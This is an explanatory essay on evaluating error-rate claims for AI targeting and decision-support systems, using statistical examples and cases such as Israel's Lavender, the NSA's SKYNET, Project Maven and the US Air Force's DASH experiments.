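# Judging error rate claims for AI decision support when the baseline is unknown

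## What an error rate claim asserts, and what can be missing from it

An AI decision support system is software that suggests or ranks options, such as targets, and formally leaves the decision to a person. Armies have used computer aids for decades. Most followed fixed rules, while the newer systems infer patterns from large amounts of data. Israel reportedly used several in Gaza, including Lavender, which scored residents on how likely they were to be militants. Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that US commanders used Palantir's Maven Smart System to pick priority targets and help choose weapons in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

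People who build and buy AI decision support systems often say that the systems make few mistakes, or fewer than people make without them. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Arthur Holland Michel notes that many regard such tools as less prone to error than older methods, partly because software does not tire or lose concentration. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, objects that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI "remain untested".

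Testing an AI decision support tool means finding its error rate, the number of errors divided by the number of cases. A complete claim that the rate is low states four things: what counts as an error, how many cases there were, what reference standard was used (the evidence assessors accept as the truth), and what the baseline was (the error rate of the process the AI is compared with, usually people working without it). If any of these is missing, the claim may still be true, but an outsider cannot tell whether it is.

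### From data to strike

The software is one part of a pipeline that runs from raw data to action. By Klare's account, Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It then helps commanders identify targets and rank them by importance, finds the unit best placed to strike each one, and proposes a line of attack and a munition. An officer is supposed to review every target before anyone gives the order to strike. Afterward, the system goes through the damage reports and draws up a new list of targets. In the essay *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, benvanroo, the head of a defence AI company, counts four of six basic steps that Maven could perform in 2024. The six are identifying things of interest, locating them, filtering out unlawful targets, setting priorities, assigning units and firing.

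An error rate for the software is therefore not an error rate for the pipeline. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a false output from a decision support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Good reviewers can make the pipeline better than the software, but reviewers with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, add nothing. The ICRC warns of officers who merely "rubber stamp" the software's suggestions. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software improves human decisions. Testing the software alone cannot show whether it does.

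### What counts as an error

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The lawyer Renato Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) divides this duty into three stages, each of which can go wrong. First, someone decides which groups the law allows an army to attack. Then a person or software classifies each individual as a member of such a group or not. Finally, the attackers have to find the person they classified and be sure they have the right one. In the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners mistook it for a different building. This was a failure of identification, the third stage, and no amount of care in classifying targets would have prevented it. A figure for how well software classifies people doesn't cover errors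 of that kind.

Some civilian deaths involve no mistake, at least in the legal sense. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, so an attack can be lawful even when commanders expect it to kill civilians. They may judge those deaths acceptable, go ahead, and afterwards record a correct strike on a correct target.

Suppose a military campaign carries out 1,000 strikes. Twenty hit the wrong target and kill civilians, and another 130 hit the right target and kill civilians whose deaths the commanders foresaw. The share of strikes on a wrongly identified target is 2 percent. The share of harmful strikes, meaning those that killed or injured at least one civilian, by mistake or as an accepted side effect, is 15 percent. An army that reports 2 percent and a monitoring group that reports 15 percent may agree about every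 strike. Neither figure separates out strikes that hit the correct target but killed ten civilians when planners expected one death. Armies may also use AI to estimate civilian harm in advance, so the software can cause this kind of error too.

A civilian death count also depends on how "civilian" is defined. CBS News, in *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), notes that the Pentagon's total for 2025 did not include any deaths from air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Trump administration calls the people it targets there "narco-terrorists", according to The Jerusalem Post. Leaving them out of a civilian count is correct if that label is accurate, but otherwise the total is too low by the number of civilians killed on the boats.

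### Two rates with similar names

Even when everyone agrees on what an error is, there are two different ways to turn errors into a percentage, and much confusion about AI targeting comes from mixing them up. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system flags. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that are innocent.

A hypothetical territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. Software finds 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

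| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,700 | 960,300 | 970,000 |
| Total | 36,700 | 963,300 | 1,000,000 |

The false positive rate is 9,700 out of 970,000, or 1 percent. The false discovery rate is 9,700 out of 36,700, or 26 percent. So about one in four names on the target list is wrong, although only 1 percent of civilians are on it. The maker of the software could also truthfully say that it classified 98.7 percent of people correctly, but software that never flagged anybody would classify 97 percent correctly.

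The gap arises because there are so many more civilians than fighters. If *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *s* the share of fighters that the software finds, and *f* the false positive rate, then

false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *s p*].

With *p* = 0.03, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01, this gives a false discovery rate of 0.26. If the territory held 3,000 fighters instead of 30,000, the same software would find 2,700 of them and flag 9,970 other people, so 79 percent of the list would be wrong. Nobody can work out the false discovery rate from the false positive rate without knowing how many fighters there are, and in a war that number is usually disputed.

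Human review can lower the share of flagged names that are wrong. If reviewers in the first example removed half of the wrongly flagged people and kept every fighter, 4,850 of the remaining 31,850 names would be wrong, or 15 percent. If they approved every name, the share would stay at 26 percent.

The same arithmetic applies on a larger scale to SKYNET, a program the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to search Pakistani phone records for likely terrorists. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) describes leaked slides that gave a false positive rate of 0.008 percent in some tests and 0.18 percent in others. The records covered about 55 million people, so these rates correspond to about 4,400 and 99,000 people wrongly flagged. Even if the records contained 5,000 real terrorists and the program found them all, nearly half of those it flagged would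 be innocent at the lower rate and 95 percent at the higher. The program apparently flagged Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose reporting involved frequent travel to conflict areas. It is not publicly known how many flagged people human analysts weeded out, or what happened to the rest.

### Out of how many cases

On 14 May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, told a Senate committee that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used against Iran, according to a transcript from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand Presses The Pentagon On Cost Of Iran War* (2026). The investigation concerned the strike on a girls' school in Minab. At the same hearing Cooper spoke of one incident "after more than 13,000 strikes", according to a transcript from Senator Mark Kelly's office, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly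 Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*. The White House had counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Munitions, strikes and targets are different units. If a strike took three munitions on average, the rate per strike would be three times the rate per munition for the same events.

Cooper was describing the campaign as a whole and gave no rate for Maven or any other software. But people tend to infer such a rate from numbers like these.

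How far a rate can be trusted also depends on the number of cases. In the US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments, AI tools and military staff drew up plans for the same simulated problems, such as an air strike or the rescue of a drifting ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans in the third experiment were viable, but it does not give the number of plans. The result would be 97 percent whether evaluators rejected one plan out of 33 or 30 out of 1,000.

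Statisticians express the difference with a 95 percent interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data if the cases are a fair sample. For one bad plan in 33, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 16 percent. For 30 in 1,000, it narrows to about 2 to 4 percent. The 95 percent describes the method: about 95 of every 100 intervals calculated this way from fair samples would contain the true rate.

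The proviso about a fair sample matters here because cases that look separate may not be independent. In the second DASH experiment, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. For one tool, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, so one fault lay behind at least two thirds of that tool's bad recommendations. Errors with a shared cause give an evaluator far less information than the same number of independent errors, and an interval computed as if there had been 6,000 separate cases would be much too narrow. The effective number of independent cases is somewhere between 20 and 6,000, probably nearer to 20.

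### Judged by what

Testing software requires someone to determine which outputs were right, and for SKYNET there was little evidence for doing so. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports that the test used seven known terrorists and a random sample of 100,000 phone users. The large sample gives a usable estimate of how often the program flags ordinary people, but seven terrorists are too few to give much of an estimate of how often it finds them. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, quoted by ZME Science, said the model would miss any terrorist who behaved differently from the ones it had learned from.

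In a war the reference standard is often just the army's own record of its mistakes. Cooper's "one" was a count of open investigations. When Gillibrand asked about press reports that strikes had hit 22 schools and several hospitals, Cooper said there was no indication of this, then acknowledged that the command had not investigated the reports. This way of counting treats any strike that nobody investigates as free of error. According to a New York Times article in the Miami Herald, the testimony implied a nearly perfect record, which a monitoring group called "ridiculous".

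The recorded error rate depends on the detection probability, the chance that investigators find and record an error that happened. If it is one in ten, then on average ten errors happened for every one recorded. The detection probability depends in turn on how hard people look. Senator Kelly told Cooper that the command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Cooper agreed, but said that the other nine now did related work elsewhere and that dozens or even hundreds of people took part in protecting civilians. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database. Cooper may be right that the work continues, but if it doesn't, the recorded error rate could fall with no change in the bombing.

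### Compared with what

Every process for choosing targets makes some errors, so a commander cannot decide whether to use the software from its error rate alone. The third DASH experiment included a human baseline. Staff took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 percent of those plans were viable, compared with 97 percent for the software. That difference looks decisive, and chance alone would hardly explain it even if each side had produced only a few dozen plans.

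The comparison between the AI tools and the human planners is flawed. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, listed the caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the staff problems outside their normal training, on unfamiliar data, with an hour to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet in the briefing material beforehand. The time pressure is a weak objection, since real operations are stressful too and Ohlund wanted the test to be realistic. A stronger objection is that the Air Force compared the best of several tools with the typical human result. A fairer baseline would be experienced planners on familiar problems,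 but nobody has reported how they would have done. A plan can also be viable even if the people it targets are not combatants.

For actual strikes, the baseline is usually missing altogether. Benvanroo, in *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, argues that in many cases humans will probably make more mistakes than AI, relying on the safety record of self-driving cars. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made American targeting more accurate. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a misidentification. Such disasters make it hard to believe that past targeting was free of errors, but they don't give an error rate, because the total number of strikes and the number of hidden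 errors are unknown.

Even with a good baseline, a reader still has to check scale, because a lower error rate can produce more errors. Suppose analysts working alone approve 1,000 targets a month, of which 10 percent are wrong, and with software they approve 10,000, of which 5 percent are wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of wrong targets rises from 100 to 500 a month. On Wolf's reading of the law, if the slower method produces fewer false positives, choosing it is itself a precaution, and an army has to weigh the civilians it would spare against the military disadvantage of going slower.

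### Eight cases

The parts of an error rate claim are easiest to examine in cases where only one of them is badly in doubt. Eight cases allow this, all but one of them military. Lavender has a reported accuracy of 90 percent, but it is unclear who judged the sample and on what evidence. Maven's detection scores measure how well software finds objects in images, not how often it leads to a wrong strike. The air war on Islamic State produced two counts of the same strikes, and in Gaza the lists of the dead are incomplete. Strikes in Somalia from before and after Maven provide a baseline of a kind, if nothing else important changed in between. At Minab the question is how much anyone can infer about a rate from a single event. Driving and breast screening are the civilian exception, because researchers there measured how often people err on their own. An army could do something similar for targeting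 by rerunning old target files with and without the software.

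## Israel's Lavender system and the claim of 90 percent accuracy

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had checked Lavender's choices by hand and found about 90 percent of them correct. His article, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), appeared in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, and the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reprints most of it. It relied on six anonymous intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the Gaza war. +972 also shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, which published its own version (Fortune, 2024). The two versions amount to one piece of evidence, since any mistake the officers made would appear in both. Little else is public, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that information about Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli analysts.

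### What the officers described

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to "incriminate" each one, which meant cross-checking evidence of the person's role, finding the address and learning when the target was at home. The work was slow, but there were only a few dozen targets. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. It did not know who the junior members were, because it had not routinely tracked them before the war.

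Lavender was meant to find militants. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The software picked out characteristics these people shared and searched for those traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of useful characteristics for such a machine, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

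At first Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and concluded that it was right about 90 percent of them. The army then gave officers blanket approval to adopt its lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence or ask why the software had chosen a name. According to the officers, the only check on a junior target's identity was confirming that the person was a man, because the army assumed the armed groups had no women in their ranks. An officer whom Abraham calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and described himself as a "stamp of approval".

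B. said that the list reached 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number changed all the time with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the software brought up police officers and civil defence workers. On days when the officers ran out of targets, they lowered the rating a person needed to qualify for a strike.

The officers disagreed about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One of them, E., said the army stopped it after the first week or two to save munitions. Another said the army put everyone Lavender had marked into its tracking systems a few weeks into the war. If E. is right, most of these strikes came before the army approved the automatic use of the lists, and the 90 percent figure has little bearing on them.

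### The army's account

The army denied most of this. It told +972 that it does not use AI to incriminate people, that its tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. It also denied that any kill list existed. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes a statement to the Guardian in which the army called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of terrorist organisations. An army spokesman, Shoshani, said that it was not a list of operatives eligible for attack. SpaceWar found the distinction hard to follow because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, which makes a database of supposed Hamas members in effect a list of potential targets.

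Lavender needs an error rate even if it is called a database, because entries in a database can be wrong. The army's account of its analysts matters more. If they examined every name independently, the 10 percent error rate applies only to the software, and the whole process may have been much more accurate. If they spent 20 seconds checking for a male voice, the whole process would have nearly the same error rate as the software. Both accounts could be accurate if units ignored the rules, because the army was describing its directives and the officers were describing their practice.

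A 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University gives some support to the officers' description. "Colonel Yoav", a commander of Unit 8200's AI centre, described a tool that the army had used in Gaza in May 2021 to find "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set the threshold for attack, though he stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture makes it hard to believe that the army had only a filing system, but it does not confirm the sample check or the 20 seconds.

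The dispute revived in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's shorthand for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’* (2026), Abraham and Szor say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. A military official replied in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had worked only in the first, intelligence analysis. In the official's account, a different intelligence officer then verifies the material, planners choose the weapon and timing, lawyers review the plan, and a commander decides. Current intelligence is checked a last time before the strike, and a separate unit reviews the outcome afterwards. The official added that AI neither produces target lists nor approves strikes, and conceded that the army had not seen the whole film.

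The official's objection partly weakens the testimony about how many civilians died, since an analyst may not know that a later stage reduced the expected harm. It is a weaker objection to the sample check, which was intelligence work. Some of the six officers in the 2024 report also described work beyond analysis, and one said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. Doubt about the software also extended beyond anonymous critics. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Washington Post found that senior officers had argued about the quality of intelligence gathered by AI and whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny.

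If the seventh stage works as the official described, the army could calculate from its records how often it struck the wrong person. It has published no such rate, and no second check of Lavender's list seems to be public. On a web page about its data tools, updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) objects that media reports about Lavender rely on unidentified sources. That is true, and the 90 percent figure depends on the same sources.

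### Ten percent of what?

The checkers sampled only people Lavender had already selected, so the 10 percent error rate is a false discovery rate. The 90 percent is therefore not the share of Gaza's residents whom Lavender classified correctly.

The 10 percent cannot be the false positive rate, because Lavender would then have wrongly flagged a tenth of Gaza's civilians, or more than 220,000 people, about six times the length of the list at its peak. A false discovery rate of 10 percent means 3,700 wrong names out of 37,000, which is about 0.16 percent of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, or one person in 600.

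It is less clear what the checkers were looking for. The report describes the check in one place as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere it describes the 10 percent as people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing. Those are different tests, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, and police officers and civil defence workers are generally civilians under the law of war unless they take part in the fighting. If the checkers examined 400 people and confirmed 360 as affiliated, but 36 of those 360 were civil servants with no military role, the error rate would be 10 percent by the looser test and 19 percent (76 of 400) by the stricter one.

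An officer who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. He said this made the software more likely to pick out civilians with similar patterns of communication. If the checkers used the same loose definition of a militant as the trainers, they would have counted many of those people as correct identifications.

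### How much chance allows

Nobody has published the exact size of the sample. With an invented sample of 400 people, 40 of them wrong, the standard formula for the 95 percent interval is

*e* ± 1.96 × √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*),

where *e* is the error rate in the sample and *n* is the number of people in it. With *e* = 0.10 and *n* = 400, the margin is about 3 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 7 to 13 percent. For a list of 37,000 that means roughly 2,600 to 4,800 wrong names.

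The vagueness of "several hundred" matters little, because the confidence interval would be about 6 to 14 percent with 200 people and 8 to 12 percent with 900. Random selection was a sound choice, and if the checkers judged every case correctly, a sample of this size would have been enough to show that the error rate was neither 1 percent nor 30 percent. The more serious doubts are about the checkers' judgments, and the formula for the interval does not include errors in those.

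### Names that nobody could settle

In wartime, checkers will be unable to decide some cases. Phones change hands, and people leave organisations or help them informally. One officer asked whether former members of Hamas, or people who draw no salary from it but help it "with all sorts of things", count as operatives. More surveillance would not settle that, because the question is how to define an operative.

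Suppose that in the sample of 400 the checkers confirm 300 people, reject 40 and cannot decide about 60. There are three ways to report this:

- If the checkers count all 60 as correct, the error rate is 40 out of 400, or 10 percent.
- If they leave the 60 out, it is 40 out of 340, or about 12 percent.
- If they count all 60 as wrong, it is 100 out of 400, or 25 percent.

Without further evidence, the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 10 to 25 percent. For the whole list, that would mean between 3,700 and 9,250 wrong names, and allowing for sampling chance widens the range to about 7 to 29 percent. Checking 4,000 people instead of 400 would make the margin from chance much smaller, but if checkers still could not decide about 15 percent of them, the gap between 10 and 25 percent would remain.

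The officers did not say how the army treated undecided cases. Leaving them out of the accuracy figure is reasonable only if they resemble the decided ones, and they probably don't, since a person with weak links to an armed group is harder to classify than a commander. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, which is a reason to count undecided cases as errors.

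### Checkers who make mistakes

So far the arithmetic has assumed that whenever the checkers reached a verdict, it was right. But their verdicts were the reference standard, which can also contain errors. If checkers wrongly confirm one non-member in five, they catch only 80 percent of Lavender's errors. The 10 percent error rate they observe is then 80 percent of the true rate, which is 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 percent.

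Checkers can also make the opposite mistake and reject someone who really is a member. Let *e* be the true error rate, *m* the share of wrong names that checkers miss and *r* the share of right names that they reject. The error rate they observe, *o*, is

*o* = *e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*r*,

and solving for the true rate gives

*e* = (*o* − *r*) / (1 − *m* − *r*).

Epidemiologists correct disease surveys in the same way when the test is unreliable. If the checkers miss one wrong name in five and reject one real member in twenty, the true error rate is 0.05 / 0.75, or about 7 percent, which is below the reported 10 percent. Imperfect checking can therefore overstate the error rate as well as understate it. The next table assumes that checkers never reject a real member.

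| Wrong names that checkers miss | True error rate if they observe 10 percent | Wrong names in a list of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 percent | 3,700 |
| One in five | 12.5 percent | 4,625 |
| Half | 20 percent | 7,400 |
| Four in five | 50 percent | 18,500 |

No one outside the army can say which row is closest. The officers give no indication that the army had a second team repeat the check, which would at least have shown how often two analysts disagreed.

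A measured error rate can depend heavily on how reviewers judge errors. *One note in three* (2026) examined clinical notes written by three AI products that listen to medical consultations. When the researchers changed only the review standard, the share of notes with at least one flagged error rose from 28 to 97 percent. The study also describes a company that advertised a 90.2 percent rate for the information its product captured, but counted only major or critical omissions as defects. Deciding whether a doctor's note omits something is surely easier than deciding whether a stranger belongs to a secret organisation.

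### The same files, the same mistakes

Correcting the figure requires a value for *m*, which may have been high. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". The software then read the phone's records correctly but linked them to the wrong person. An analyst who opens the same file sees the same messages to militants and confirms the name.

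Suppose a hypothetical sample of 400 names contains 80 that are wrong. In 40 cases the software misread good evidence, for instance by confusing two people with the same name and nickname, and the checkers notice. In the other 40 the file is wrong because the phone has a new owner, and the checkers notice none of them. They report an error rate of 10 percent when the true rate is 20. More time with the same file would not help, and neither would more analysts, since a second reviewer reading the same record adds little evidence.

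This may overstate the problem. The officers knew about the phones, so somebody must have found at least some of these errors, perhaps by listening to calls or after a strike. The sample check may have caught some too. But the army had few independent sources to check against, since it had not tracked junior members before the war. It needed evidence that Lavender had not used, such as a captured membership list or payroll.

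Analysts are also less separate from the software than they seem. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that Israel collects too much raw data for people to clean by hand, so AI typically sorts it before an analyst sees it. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. An analyst who works from faulty data may count as independent of the software under the army's directives and still repeat its errors.

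### A rate measured at one threshold

The sample came from the people Lavender was flagging about two weeks into the war. The officers did not say that the sample's 10 percent error rate and the peak of 37,000 names refer to the same list, although the calculations above multiply them.

When a system ranks people by likelihood, lowering the threshold adds people the system is less sure about. Suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 people with the highest ratings are wrongly listed, or 10 percent. The army then needs more targets and lowers the threshold to add 17,000 people, 40 percent of whom are wrongly listed. The longer list has 8,800 errors among 37,000 names, or 24 percent. The 90 percent accuracy figure no longer holds, even though the software has not changed and the original check was accurate. If the army had instead found 10 percent errors at the lowest threshold and later raised it,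 the real error rate would have been below 10 percent.

Two other changes could have had a similar effect. The army was killing people on the list, and B. said that it finished its targets "very quickly". If strikes removed members faster than new people joined, the share of members among those who remained would fall, and the false discovery rate would rise even at a fixed threshold. The war was also making the data worse. One officer said Palestinians were changing phones all the time and losing contact with their families. A check from the second week could not measure the effect of later displacement.

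Another officer explained the army's reasoning that even if you don't know the machine is right about a person, "you know that statistically it's fine". But the chance of error for a particular person can be much higher than the average for the list. In the example, a newly added person has a 40 percent chance of being a civilian, although the officer who approves the strike has heard that the software is right nine times out of ten. To use the figure properly, the army would have needed a separate sample for each band of ratings and a new check whenever it moved the threshold or changed the definition.

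### What 20 seconds can catch

Confirming that a target is male removes all the women listed by mistake but none of the men, such as a militant's brother or son who now has his phone. If a fifth of 3,700 wrong names were women, the check would remove 740 people and leave 2,960 wrong names out of 36,260, or 8 percent.

At twenty seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five to six working weeks. At an hour each, the review would take 37,000 hours, or about a month for 100 analysts working 12 hours a day. An hour might not be enough to establish that someone is a militant, but these numbers weaken one officer's argument, in defense of the short review, that there is no time in war to incriminate every target. The army had a choice between a shorter review and a slower campaign. B. also attributed the short review to the software "getting it right" most of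 the time, which is how automation bias tends to begin.

### Bystanders, missed fighters and the human baseline

Even a perfectly measured false discovery rate would leave out most of the people the strikes killed. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Another, A., described a typical calculation as one Hamas member plus ten others in the house. If 1,000 strikes followed that pattern, with everyone in the house killed and 10 percent of the targets wrong, they would kill 900 members of Hamas, 100 people wrongly identified as members and 10,000 bystanders, so 92 percent of the dead would be civilians. Improving the list from 90 to 95 percent accuracy would save 50 of those 10,100 civilians. With two bystanders per strike instead of ten, 70 percent of the dead would still be civilians.

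The example is not an estimate, since A. gave no average and the actual toll is a separate problem. But it shows why a dispute about Lavender's claimed 10 percent error rate can miss the decisions that mattered most, which were whether to bomb people at home and how many others could die with them. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, who concluded that Lavender violates the law of war, discuss this wider harm in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026).

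The 90 percent figure also does not account for errors in locating the target. Some officers told Abraham that strikes hit homes when the intended person was elsewhere, because nobody had verified the location in real time, and Abraham and Szor say this happened in many cases. If one target in ten were absent, at the same rate whether or not the name was right, 81 percent of strikes would hit a real member.

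Defenders reply that AI can reduce the harm to bystanders. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, the intelligence expert Matías Rott explains that software can model a building's surroundings and help planners choose the weapon and direction of attack that endanger the fewest neighbours. The article notes that, by the officers' own account, a strike still depended on a collateral damage check. This fairly corrects any claim that Lavender alone decided who died. However, Abraham's report describes software that miscounted the civilians in each household, so the estimate of harm needs its own error rate. The official who spoke to i24NEWS denied that commanders had a fixed allowance of civilian deaths and said that the interviewee had probably confused this with the level at which a senior commander must approve the strike.

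The 90 percent figure also leaves out the fighters Lavender missed, because the checkers looked only at people it had flagged. If 33,300 of the 37,000 flagged names were right and the armed groups had 40,000 members, Lavender missed 6,700 members, or 17 percent. Estimating this by sampling would be laborious, because those 6,700 people would be among more than two million others, and a random sample of 400 unflagged residents would include about one of them. The number of missed members matters for comparing methods, because any system can achieve a low false discovery rate by flagging only the most obvious cases.

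Nobody has reported how often the army's analysts were wrong without Lavender. B. defended the software by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right, since grief and anger plausibly make people worse judges of evidence. But the earlier process dealt with a few dozen senior commanders, about whom the army knew a great deal, so even a measured error rate for it would be weak evidence of how well people can identify junior members.

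It is also uncertain what the army would have done without the software. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made the scale of the bombing possible, and that precision is no restraint if it leads to many more strikes. He recounts that about 48 hours into the war the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had hit 1,500 targets and did not have 5,000 approved ones. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 2014 war. On Ben Daniel's reading, the army would have run short of targets without AI, so the right comparison for many of Lavender's strikes is no strike at all. But a defender could take Netanyahu's reply to mean that the alternative was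 bombing with even less regard for who was inside. Similarly, one of the officers called the junior militants "garbage targets" but found bombing them more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises purely for deterrence.

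## How Project Maven's detection scores relate to wrong strikes

Nobody has reported how often Israeli analysts erred without Lavender, but a human score is available for comparison with Project Maven, the Pentagon program that brought AI into American targeting. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In bad conditions Maven's score fell below 30 percent. These scores cover only part of one early step in the targeting pipeline, so it does not follow that 40 percent of strikes planned with Maven go wrong, or that an officer with Maven makes more than twice as many mistakes as one without it.

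### What the software recognises

The Pentagon set up Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the program, describes five people watching footage all day and still missing a lot. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem where occasional failures would not be disastrous.

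The software uses computer vision, learning from labelled pictures to mark objects in new pictures and name their type. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. A label such as "vehicle" does not establish who is in the vehicle or whether the law allows an attack on it. The Maven Smart System combines these detections with other intelligence from about 179 data feeds. The platform now also uses language models, but by Manson's account they speed up later decisions and do not search the images.

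A correct detection can therefore lead to a wrong strike. In October 2019, while US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed. Shabibi recounts that the ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's right arm. The survivor, Barakat, told NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim. If Barakat is right, the strike killed civilians, but the detection would still count as correct in a test.

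Some detection errors also lower the score without endangering anybody. Early versions of Maven mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus, Manson says in NPR's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). Anyone looking at the screen will ignore a school bus in the sky, but such mistakes did make operators stop using the software.

### Scores that count different things

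Reports of Maven's early performance seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that the software was about 80 percent accurate a week after its first combat trials began in the Middle East in December 2017. But Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of the detections were wrong during Maven's early use in Somalia.

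Software can find most of the real objects in a video and still get most of its labels wrong. Suppose a drone films 1,000 people, vehicles and buildings. The software labels 800 of them correctly and also puts 900 labels on rocks, trees and shadows. Its recall, the share of real objects it finds, is 80 percent. Its false discovery rate, the share of its labels that are wrong, is 53 percent, or 900 of 1,700.

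Bloomberg's scores of 60 percent for the software and 84 percent for analysts appear to be recall scores, which leave out false alarms. For example, in a field with 100 tanks and 900 tractors, the software might find 60 tanks and mistake 30 tractors for tanks, while the analysts find 84 tanks and mistake 100 tractors for them. Then 33 percent of the software's identifications would be wrong (30 of 90), compared with 54 percent of the analysts' (100 of 184), even though the analysts have higher recall. If the false alarm counts were reversed, the analysts would do better on both measures. The 84 percent is a human baseline for finding targets, but judging the risk to civilians also requires one for false alarms.

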